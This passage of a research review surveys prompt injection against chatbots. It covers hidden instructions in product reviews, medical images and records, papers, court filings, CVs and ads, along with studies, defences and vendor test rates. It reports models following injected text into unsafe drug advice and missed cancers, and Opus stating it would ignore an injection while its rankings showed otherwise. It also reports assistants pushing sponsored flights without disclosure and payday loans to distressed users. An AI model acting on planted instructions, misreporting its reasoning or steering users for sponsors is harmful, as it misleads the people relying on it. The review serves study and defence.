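| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 14% | 0% |

The instruction alone more than doubled the hit rate on GPT-4o-mini, made no clear difference on Haiku, and cut the rate sharply on Sonnet and Opus. The drop from 54% to zero that the paper reports for Opus comes from the combined version, so it does not measure the effect of the instruction alone.

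Paeng did not report results for the instruction alone with the three GPT-5 models. Some of the increase in their hit rates could come from the extra text about the earbuds, since GPT-4o-mini's hit rate also rose, from 40% to 52%, when the document got longer.

Length does not explain the drop on Claude. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a text three times as long, made from two other Edifier reviews, the hit rate rose slightly on both Sonnet and Opus.

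The drop on Opus, from 27 trials in 50 to 4, is far too large to be chance. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Its hits fell from 13 to 4, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the instruction had no effect. Paeng made many such comparisons and treats the Sonnet result as supporting evidence only. All the trials used the same question and nearly the same documents, so more of them would not show whether the effect holds for other kinds of product or other languages.

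A shopper would have seen no sign that anything was wrong. Neither Claude model ever refused to answer. In the combined version, Opus mostly recommended Apple, Samsung and Sony earbuds instead.

### Whether the penalty reaches unaltered documents

Paeng argues that the instruction also suppresses the brand's other, unaltered documents. To test this, Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of Sennheiser earbuds. If a model merely ignores a document that contains an instruction, its hit rate should be about the same as when the document is missing.

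| Documents about the Edifier earbuds | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Four unaltered | 54% | 26% |
| Three unaltered, the fourth removed | 28% | 8% |
| Three unaltered, one with the instruction only | 8% | 8% |
| Three unaltered, one with everything combined | 0% | 2% |

Sonnet's hit rate was 8% both when the document contained the instruction and when the document was missing, so Sonnet may have disregarded that document. The combined version had a hit rate of 2%, but that is one hit instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

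The evidence for a wider penalty therefore comes from Opus. Paeng compares the 28% without the document to the 0% with everything combined. A cleaner comparison is between that 28% (14 trials in 50) and the 8% (4 in 50) with the instruction alone. By Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. So the instruction probably did make Opus give less weight to the three clean documents, but the evidence is weaker than the fall to zero suggests.

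Paeng calls this a brand-level penalty, but the documents covered only one main product per brand, so the experiment cannot show whether other Edifier products would be penalised too. Paeng also acknowledges that the models may have reacted to recurring words instead of recognising a brand.

When the altered document was about Apple's AirPods, the Edifier hit rate stayed roughly the same on all three Claude models, so the models had not started to discount every document.

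Paeng repeated the combined version with documents about Apple and Samsung earbuds. Opus's recommendation rate fell from 76% to 42% for Apple's AirPods and from 34% to 20% for Samsung's Galaxy Buds, though the Samsung drop could be chance. Sonnet showed no clear change for either product, and Haiku recommended both more often. Paeng says the pattern holds across three brands, but this refers only to the order of the models, with Haiku's result always the most favourable and Opus's the least. Opus showed a clear drop for two of the three brands, and Sonnet for one.

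### Possible reasons for the drop

Paeng argues that safety training teaches Claude to treat injected commands as a violation, and that the model then treats the whole brand as less trustworthy. The experiment cannot confirm this because it compared finished models from two companies, and those models differ in much more than safety training. Paeng puts Haiku in the same training category as Sonnet and Opus, yet the instruction alone had no clear effect on Haiku. Testing the same model before and after the relevant training would provide much better evidence.

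In another experiment, Paeng had Opus and Sonnet state whether each document contained an injection, explain how they would handle it and then rank the products. Both models detected the injection every time, but Opus's written reasoning was evidently a poor guide to its rankings. In 96% of trials, Opus wrote that it would ignore the instruction and judge the products on their merits. The earbuds still made the top two in only 4% of trials, compared with 72% with clean documents and a similar request to reason first.

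Some distrust would be reasonable, since a shopper who discovers that one review was rigged may well doubt the product's other favourable reviews. But the model cannot tell whether the seller or someone else planted the instruction, and Paeng notes that a company could suffer from text planted by a competitor. The experiment did not test this in a working search system.

Paeng also tried changes to the system prompt. A warning to ignore injected instructions raised Opus's hit rate from 8% to 20% and left Sonnet's at 6%. Telling the models to judge by noise cancellation, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price worked better, with hit rates of 36% for Opus and 22% for Sonnet.

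According to the paper, none of these changes restored the original rates, but Sonnet's 22% is only two trials short of its original 26%. Paeng did not test the list of criteria on clean documents, so some of the improvement may have come from the earbuds' good specifications rather than from fairer treatment of the altered document.

### Models that rank search results

Other models almost always followed injected instructions when ranking documents. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as rerankers. Each model received a search query with two or four passages and picked the most relevant one. The researchers then added an instruction to a passage the model had not picked and asked again.

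Given two passages and a direct command to choose the altered one, GPT-4.1-mini switched to it in 99% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in all of them. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the command's success rate rose from 16% on the smallest model to 99% on the largest. A different instruction, which redefined what counts as relevant, succeeded only 8% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

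The success rate averaged only about 3% for two Flan-T5 models, which have an older design with separate components for reading the input and writing the answer. The researchers suggest that this design helps a model detect text that does not fit its surroundings. However, the Flan-T5 models could not produce a usable answer when asked to rank a full list, so they would not be a simple replacement.

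The study also used nDCG@10 to measure the damage to a whole page of search results. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten. Injected instructions lowered the average score across 15 models from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 of plain keyword search.

For that test, the researchers put an instruction in every irrelevant document among the 100 candidates. They say such conditions are often unlikely in practice, since an attacker would have to know which documents were irrelevant and be able to alter them all. A seller who altered one page would do far less damage to the overall results, though that page could still move up in the ranking.

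This ranker study does not contradict Paeng's experiment, because it included no Claude models and took its passages from standard search collections, not product reviews. Neither study tested a chatbot in which one company's model reranks the documents and another's writes the answer, but both effects could occur there. An instruction might then raise a document's rank but make the answering model less likely to recommend the product.

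### Persuasion without instructions

In Paeng's experiment, persuasive text with no instruction to the model raised Sonnet's hit rate from 26% to 70%, while the instruction alone lowered it to 8%. The persuasive text raised the hit rate on all seven models, and only the increases on GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance.

Caville and colleagues found a similar difference when they edited saved web pages to promote real businesses. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan pizza. In the tests of visible page text, false claims and made-up ranked lists put the promoted business first in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for commands. The business never came first in 160 reruns of the searches with unaltered pages.

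Sonnet 5 sometimes described the commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from. False claims were harder to detect because they looked like ordinary web content. In one run, the answer attributed an invented rating to the promoted business's own marketing when the business was in second place, but stated the rating as fact once the business reached first place.

These successes usually took several attempts. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded with the first edit. In repeat tests, the successful edits worked 58% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 94% of the time on Haiku.

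The study can't show whether commands also backfire, as they did in Paeng's experiment. In seven of the eight combinations of question and model, the business was missing from the original answer, so its position could not get worse.

Persuasion does not work better than commands on every model. On GPT-4o-mini, Paeng's instruction had a hit rate of 40%, compared with 24% for the persuasive text. Nestaas and colleagues also found that explicit instructions worked best on the search chatbots of 2024, although promotional text addressed to the chatbot was sometimes enough. The newer evidence that commands are less effective comes mainly from Claude models and from Chen and colleagues' finding that fake sources succeeded far more often than hidden instructions across 13 models.

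In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a test by publishing a false article on his own website. The article, which took 20 minutes to write, named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude did not repeat it.

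In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he ran the test after a tip that people were doing this all over the internet. His article contained false information but apparently no instruction to a chatbot, so this was deception rather than prompt injection. Unlike the laboratory studies, his test included the search step.

But the subject was unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for it, so one page can dominate the results. A new claim about the best earbuds would have to compete with thousands of existing reviews.

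Caville and colleagues suggest that chatbots defend against false claims by giving less weight to a ranking that only one page supports. They did not test this, and several fake pages with the same ranking could defeat it.

### Recommendations sponsored by the operator

An operator can also bias recommendations by telling its own chatbot to favour a sponsor. This is not prompt injection, because the instruction comes from the operator, but it may bias the advice a shopper gets just as much. A saved note that promotes a company can have the same effect.

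In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment that Wu and colleagues had run on 23 models. They used ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model acted as a travel-booking assistant on a website with three sponsoring airlines. It had to choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500–700.

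The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message:

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
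| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to 0–1% on eleven models and 8% on the other, IBM's granite-4.0-micro. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which was never the sponsored one. The researchers did not test a table without the price instruction, so the table may have contributed little.

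The request to disregard sponsors is better evidence that users can cancel the operator's preference, because it does not tell the model which flight to choose. It also shows that users may be able to override a mild preference in the system prompt, even though the system prompt ranks above their messages. But a shopper would have to suspect that the assistant has sponsors to make this request. When users asked to book a flight that was not sponsored, GPT-4o still mentioned a sponsored one in 79 of 100 trials, and it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 71% of those.

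The operator could also reduce the bias, but less effectively. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

The starting rates depend on what counts as a recommendation. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and it put the rate for the open-weight models at 47%. Two other classifiers put the rate for the same answers at 65% and 71%. With the request for a table and the cheapest flight, all three classifiers gave rates below 2%.

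GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10–15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 88–93% when the user had $200,000. The website's commission had little effect on this rate.

In a separate test, a general assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and the user said they were in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender or payday loans in all 100 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

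These counts come from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they would include answers that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers and estimated that fewer than 2% were counted wrongly, but 30 answers are too few to support that estimate. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

Maier and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask would not protect people in financial distress, because they are in no position to compare offers. They tested the added requests only on the flight task, so they did not measure whether a similar request would stop a chatbot from promoting payday loans.

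## Effects on medical advice and on assessments of papers, applicants and advertisements

In simulations, injected instructions have made chatbots recommend dangerous drugs as well as consumer products such as earbuds. Outside simulations, people have hidden instructions in scientific papers, court filings and a scam advertisement to get a favourable assessment from any AI that reviewed them.

### Simulated conversations with patients

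Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated dialogues between a patient and a chatbot. They tested three small general-purpose models in 12 medical situations, running each combination three times with an injected instruction and three times without it as a control.

Some of the injected instructions promoted red ginseng to patients with conditions such as diabetes or cancer, and others promoted the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a headache. The most dangerous promoted drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to pregnant patients. For the riskiest drugs, the injected text cited invented studies or guidelines.

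Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, then asked for treatment in the third turn. The researchers' software added the injected instruction to that message before the model received it. An attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked whether the unsafe advice was still there in the sixth turn.

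| Model | Unsafe advice in turn four | Unsafe advice in turn six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The models gave unsafe advice in the fourth turn of only 4 of the 108 control dialogues, so the instruction accounts for nearly all of the effect. Its effect on opioid recommendations in the sixth turn is less clear, because the models recommended opioids in 18 of 36 dialogues with the instruction and 10 of 36 without it.

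Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Its other three refusals concerned oxycodone for a cough.

The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for "extremely high-harm" scenarios and 93.3% (42 of 45) for "high-harm" ones. These figures appear to be swapped, because the paper lists five extremely high-harm scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues, and four high-harm ones, which makes 36. The correct rate for the extremely high-harm scenarios is therefore probably 93.3%.

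In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with the instruction in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five of their runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it in the control runs. With only five runs, a model that recommended the drug every time could have a true recommendation rate as low as about 50%, but the results show that larger models have this weakness too.

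### What the attacker would need

In this study, a program added the injected text to the patient's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. The model received the instruction as part of a user message, much as it would from a pre-filled link, so training it to distrust web pages would not have helped.

To use the method Lee and colleagues simulated, an attacker would first have to compromise the patient's browser or some other software between the patient and the model. Software with that much access could often change the answer on the patient's screen too, even if the model resisted every injection. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection requires no privileged access, which is true of an instruction on a public web page but not of their method.

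The 94.4% is therefore the success rate once an attacker can already alter the conversation. The study does not estimate how many patients are exposed to this. If one patient in 10,000 (an invented figure) had a malicious extension that altered every medical conversation, and the study's rate applied, about 9 in every 100,000 conversations would contain unsafe advice for this reason.

The patient would also have to act on the advice. Thalidomide and oxycodone require a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist could stop the mistake. Red ginseng is available without a prescription, and a patient who took it in place of cancer treatment could suffer serious harm. The study involved no real patients, so it does not show how many would follow such advice.

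*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests models' medical answers when instructions are injected into the user's question or into retrieved documents, for example as a false update to a treatment guideline. It scores the potential harm of each answer from 0 to 4, because an attack can succeed without putting a patient in serious danger. Across 13 models, harmful answers were more often only moderately harmful when the instruction was in a document than when it was in the question. Defences that reduced the number of harmful answers did not always reduce the number of severely harmful ones.

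These tests also skip the hardest step for an outsider, which is getting the false document to the model. Another language model did the scoring, and 27% of its judgements were unusable. The researchers counted those as unsafe, which is cautious for a safety test but could make the main rates too high.

### Medical images

Models that process images can also follow instructions written inside those images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), using scans, photographs of melanomas, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they instructed the model to report that the organ looked healthy, placing the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself or in an image sent just before.

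| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text was too faint or small for a person to notice easily. Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much worse on the two Claude models.

The researchers also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. This did not solve the problem, perhaps because the second copy received the same image. Asking the models to behave ethically cut the attacks' success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models.

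Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc, which would give an attacker a chance to alter them. They do not report a case of this happening.

A later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, suggests some improvement between model generations. Injected text lowered the average accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, and that of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 45%. Accuracy fell to 21% for both Qwen 2.5-VL and OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

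More recent models did no better in a simpler test. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, used the public websites of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to give the models 52 close-up images of skin, half showing harmless moles and half melanomas. They then added one word to each image or its file information, labelling every melanoma benign and every mole malignant.

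The models' accuracy fell from 58–62% without the labels to 0–1.9% with them, but their stated confidence stayed about the same.

A one-word label is a false statement rather than an instruction, and a model might reasonably take it for a doctor's note, but Güler and colleagues call this prompt injection. They describe the design as a worst case, because the attacker would have to know the correct diagnosis to reverse it. If the models follow correct labels as readily as wrong ones, random labels would leave accuracy at about 50%, roughly ten percentage points below the unaltered result.

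Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas in the unaltered images, which is a more immediate concern than tampering for someone who uploads a photograph of a mole.

### False statements in medical text

In medicine, as in product reviews, false claims can be as effective as commands. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added a single false sentence to each medical exam question to support a particular wrong answer. The average accuracy of 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The false sentence led models to a wrong answer on 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, and on 69.5% when it claimed the authority of a source such as a guideline.

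With extra reasoning switched on, the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still abandoned 36.1% and 65.0% of their correct answers. When the question also came with a true sentence supporting the right answer, the average share abandoned across all the models fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. A chatbot that reads several independent sources might therefore be harder to mislead than one that reads a single false document.

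Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared injected commands with injected persuasion. They also tested whether several copies of a model would catch the injected text if they discussed the case as a team of doctors might. Each copy received the same patient record, with one added passage meant to lead it to a wrong answer. Two of the eight types of passage were commands, and the other six were attempts at persuasion.

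Using a team of models instead of a single model did not reliably help. With the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the attack changed 52.2% of correct answers from a single model and 60.9% of those from a team. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 28.7% for a single model and 21.7–26.8% for two kinds of team. Every team member received the same false passage, so a team could not count on unaffected members to outvote a mistaken one.

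The best existing defences stopped both kinds of instruction when one of these teams was attacked, but they did not stop a note that attributed the wrong answer to a group of specialists. That note still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. It resembles a doctor's ordinary assessment, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

Models that had followed the added passage rejected it 84–89% of the time when the researchers separately asked them to check its claim against the patient's symptoms and test results. When the researchers built this check into the process, the attack's success rate fell to 4–7%. The study does not examine how an attacker would get the text into a patient's record.

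### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before or alongside formal publication. The instructions were for any AI reviewing the paper to write a positive review and leave out the paper's weaknesses. Authors can hide such text by making it white on a white page. A person reading the page won't see it, but software that extracts text from the file will pick it up.

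To find out whether such text works, researchers have mostly added similar text to other papers and compared AI reviews with and without it. Their results range from no clear effect to almost complete control of the verdict:

- *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction of the kind found on arXiv with GPT-4o, five times per paper. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses. Its reviews were very positive, but they had been just as positive without the instruction.
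- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) used 1,441 papers. A hidden request for praise raised the average score by about 0.35 points, to 7.21.
- Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used about 1,000 AI reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Simple instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models already recommended more than 95% of papers without them.
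- Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, used one invented medical paper. Hidden text raised the share of recommendations to accept it from 0% to nearly 100%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the models' acceptance rates without hidden text. A model that already accepts 95% of papers can accept at most 5 percentage points more. Choi and colleagues' models accepted none of the unaltered versions, so hidden text could raise their acceptance rate by far more.

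*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that AI reviewers scored papers generously. Even without hidden text, papers that ICLR had rejected received an average score above the borderline for acceptance. The paper suggests that authors had improved their work before posting it online. Another explanation, based on Keuper's results, is that AI reviewers are too lenient.

### What the hidden text did to reviews

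Choi and colleagues wrote four versions of their urology paper, one sound and three with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. They had three small models review each version 30 times under every condition. On a scale from 1 to 5, the hidden text raised the average score from 2.50 to 5.00 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 on GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 on Claude 3 Haiku.

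The hidden text also made the reviews less useful. The models found every flaw in the methods section 56.3% of the time without it and 25.6% of the time with it. With or without it, they almost never found all the flaws in the results or discussion sections.

Even when asked for a strict review, Gemini and Claude accepted the paper every time it contained the hidden text. GPT-4o mini almost never accepted it outright, but otherwise asked for only minor revisions. By contrast, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden text had no effect when the reviewer asked for criticism. That test was informal, so it does not outweigh Choi and colleagues' repeated trials, but it suggests that the reviewer's request can matter.

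The models were consistent across the 30 repetitions, but these were all of one paper, so it is unclear how the same models would treat other papers. Larger models might also behave differently.

Hidden text can also fail to reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* placed its hidden text at the end of each paper's conclusion, but LLM-Review, one of the AI reviewing systems it tested, usually cuts off long papers before that point. The study had to add the text directly to LLM-Review's input to complete the experiment.

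All of these experiments took place outside the real review process. They show that authors planted instructions and that some models follow similar ones, but none identified a paper that a journal or conference accepted because of hidden text. A human editor usually decides whether to accept a paper after several reviews, so one inflated AI review would not necessarily change the decision.

### The argument that hidden text is a trap

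Journals forbid reviewers to put confidential manuscripts into commercial chatbots, but Choi and colleagues note that reviewers increasingly do so. According to Keuper, some commentators therefore see hidden instructions as authors' self-defence against careless AI reviews. On this view, the instructions affect only reviewers who break the rules, because a reviewer who follows the rules and reads the paper will never notice the hidden text.

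The wording of the instructions weakens this defence. A harmless marker would be enough to reveal that a reviewer used AI. A request for praise is a poor detector because AI reviews are often glowing anyway. It also benefits the author if nobody discovers it, and harms editors and competing authors, who have broken no rule.

An author could sincerely object to AI reviews and still gain from the hidden instruction. Intent is hard to establish from the text alone, but the wording shows what result the author would get if the instruction worked.

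### Court filings

A plaintiff in Connecticut Superior Court made a similar argument after a judge found hidden instructions in his filings in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. The plaintiff, who was representing himself, had asked for a default judgment, and the court had denied it. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion. In tiny white text on a white background, he added instructions for any AI that processed the document to agree with him and work towards reversing the denial.

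Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an account of the decision by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, downloaded the documents from the court's website and found the hidden text in them too.

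The instruction could not have influenced the court's software, because the court does not use AI to process documents. The defendant's lawyers also received the filing, and Harris Beach Murtha warns that lawyers now routinely put their opponents' documents into AI tools. The risk is plausible, but the account contains no report of it happening in this case.

The plaintiff said he was auditing the court for secret use of AI. He told Koebler that either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI system would react to it and expose the court's use of AI. But his instruction asked for a ruling in his favour, which an audit did not require. He also hid jokes and a link to a cartoon video in filings he made after the judge had warned him about concealed text.

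On 6 August, Judge Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file documents electronically because the plaintiff had written the hidden instruction. The plaintiff can continue his case but must now bring documents to the clerk's office on paper. The judge compared hiding the text to secretly communicating with a juror during a trial. The instruction is not known to have changed any other decision.

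The judge found no earlier American decision on the subject and looked to a case from a Brazilian labour court. Two lawyers there had hidden white text in a petition, telling AI systems to review the petition but not challenge it, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The court's own AI processed the hidden instruction and flagged it, and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

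Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions tests by lawyers in which some models flagged hidden instructions and others did not. The risk will depend on how courts use AI. A summary that leaves out a weak point in one side's argument could influence even a judge who makes every decision personally.

### Job applications

Applicants have hidden similar text in their CVs, asking an AI screening system to rate them highly or recommend hiring them. There is much less evidence about the effects of this than about the effects of hidden text in scientific papers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, groups these "hire me" instructions with other real cases that were mostly minor or anecdotal. Mintz, a law firm, uses the Brazilian case to warn employers that the same method could mislead their own automated systems, but that case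 involved a court petition, so it provides little evidence of how well hidden text in a CV would work.

An injected instruction could have more effect in hiring than in peer review, because an AI reviewer can recommend almost every paper but an employer has to choose among applicants. If a screening model moves one applicant up the list, another may lose an interview. In experiments, models that rank search results have often followed instructions to choose a particular passage, and some would plausibly do the same with CVs. Those experiments did not use job descriptions or applicants, so they cannot provide a success rate for hiring.

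### Advertisement review

Advertising companies use automated systems to keep scams off their platforms, which gives scammers a reason to write instructions for those systems. Unit 42 reported a case in December 2025 and described it in more detail in March 2026. A web page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, partly by presenting the ad as already having passed a compliance check.

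Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind outside a laboratory. It calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, which suggests that the attempt succeeded. But in the same article, Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad-checking system.

The page shows that a scammer planted an instruction, but Unit 42 does not identify any review system that read the page or approved it because of the hidden text.

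Unit 42 rates attempts to get past content moderation as "high severity", based on what the attacker wanted and the harm that could follow, not on what happened. People who bought the glasses could have lost money, but the fake discount and comments would have deceived them whether or not an AI system had reviewed the page.

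## How far current chatbots resist injected instructions

No single protection stops prompt injection, so providers combine several that act at different points between a planted instruction and its effect on a user:

| Protection | When it acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking retrieved text as untrusted | When the software builds the context | The model may disregard the mark |
| Detectors that scan incoming text | Usually before the model reads the text | They miss some attacks and flag some harmless text |
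| Training on the instruction hierarchy | When the model writes its answer | It lowers the success rate without guaranteeing anything |
| Limits on tools and links | When the model tries to act | They do not change what the answer says |
| User confirmation | Just before an action | Users may approve without checking |
| Visible memory controls | After the chatbot has saved something | They help only users who look |

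*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes training and detectors as heuristic defenses. A detector makes an attack harder because the attacker must fool both the detector and the model, but it cannot guarantee that the attack will fail. It may also miss attacks unlike those in its training data. The test of the detector for product descriptions did not cover such attacks.

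Asking users to confirm actions works only if they can judge what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Willison made a similar objection about Anthropic's agent Cowork. According to VentureBeat, he thinks it is unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

An injected instruction may try to make a chatbot open a web address that carries private data to a stranger. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's Safe Url detects such attempts and shows the user exactly what data the link would send. The user must then confirm, or the software blocks the link. Users don't need to understand prompt injection to decide whether to share the data they are shown.

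### How Google protects Workspace

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google combines these protections in Gmail, Docs and its other office software, where the Gemini assistant reads users' emails and files. In an invented example, a user asks Gemini to summarise a supplier's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the conversation to an outsider. Google has several chances to prevent this:

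1. Separate machine-learning and language-model defences may catch the instruction.
2. Gemini may ignore it, because Google trains the model to disregard commands inside data while doing what the user asked.
3. If Gemini tries to forward the emails, fixed rules about which tools it may use together can stop it.
4. The software can ask the user to confirm the action.

Another set of fixed rules cleans up web addresses. When somebody discovers a new attack, Google can change all the fixed rules through a central settings system, which is faster than retraining a model.

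Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated testing, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. It reproduces each attack and generates variants of it. It uses some of the variants to train its defences and keeps others back for testing. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail with and without a defence to measure how much that defence contributes.

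This is a sound way to compare defences, but the test attacks are variants of attacks Google already knows. Good results would not show how Gemini handles a new kind of attack. Gavish says training reduced the success rate of attacks but does not say by how much. The only percentage in his post, 75%, is an increase in test data production. His post predates Gemini 4. He writes that indirect injection is not the kind of technical problem you solve and move on from.

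### Published test results

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the earlier GPT-5.6 models.

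| Test of indirect injection | Model | How the rate was counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, general test | Claude Opus 5 | After 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | After 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | After 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | After 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, browser agent | Claude Opus 5 | Across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 100% minus the published score | 2.9% |
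| | GPT-6 Luna | 100% minus the published score | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average over attempts | 3.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Average over attempts | 3.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average over attempts | 2.9% |

Rates from different tests cannot be used to rank the models. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives a third published rate for Claude Opus 5, 4.8%, and a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on instructions in documents and other outside content. The GPT-6 Astra rate is much higher than the rate for GPT-6 Sol in the table, but the tests may differ. OpenAI may also have changed its test between August and October, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users of ChatGPT, is more vulnerable than GPT-5.6 Luna.

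Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The older rates may not apply to these models, because a newer model can do better on one kind of attack and worse on another.

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser-agent scenarios, which is a strong result but doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a true rate of up to about 2% would still be compatible with no successes. The sample was presumably not random, since testers choose scenarios to cover the attacks they know about.

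OpenAI's models resist direct injection far better than indirect injection. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy, and GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

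Attack success rates can vary greatly with the attacker. OpenAI tried GPT-Red, an automated attacker, on a copy of a test from a public competition, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants, according to IT Brief UK. A low success rate among human testers may therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot can resist a capable automated attacker.

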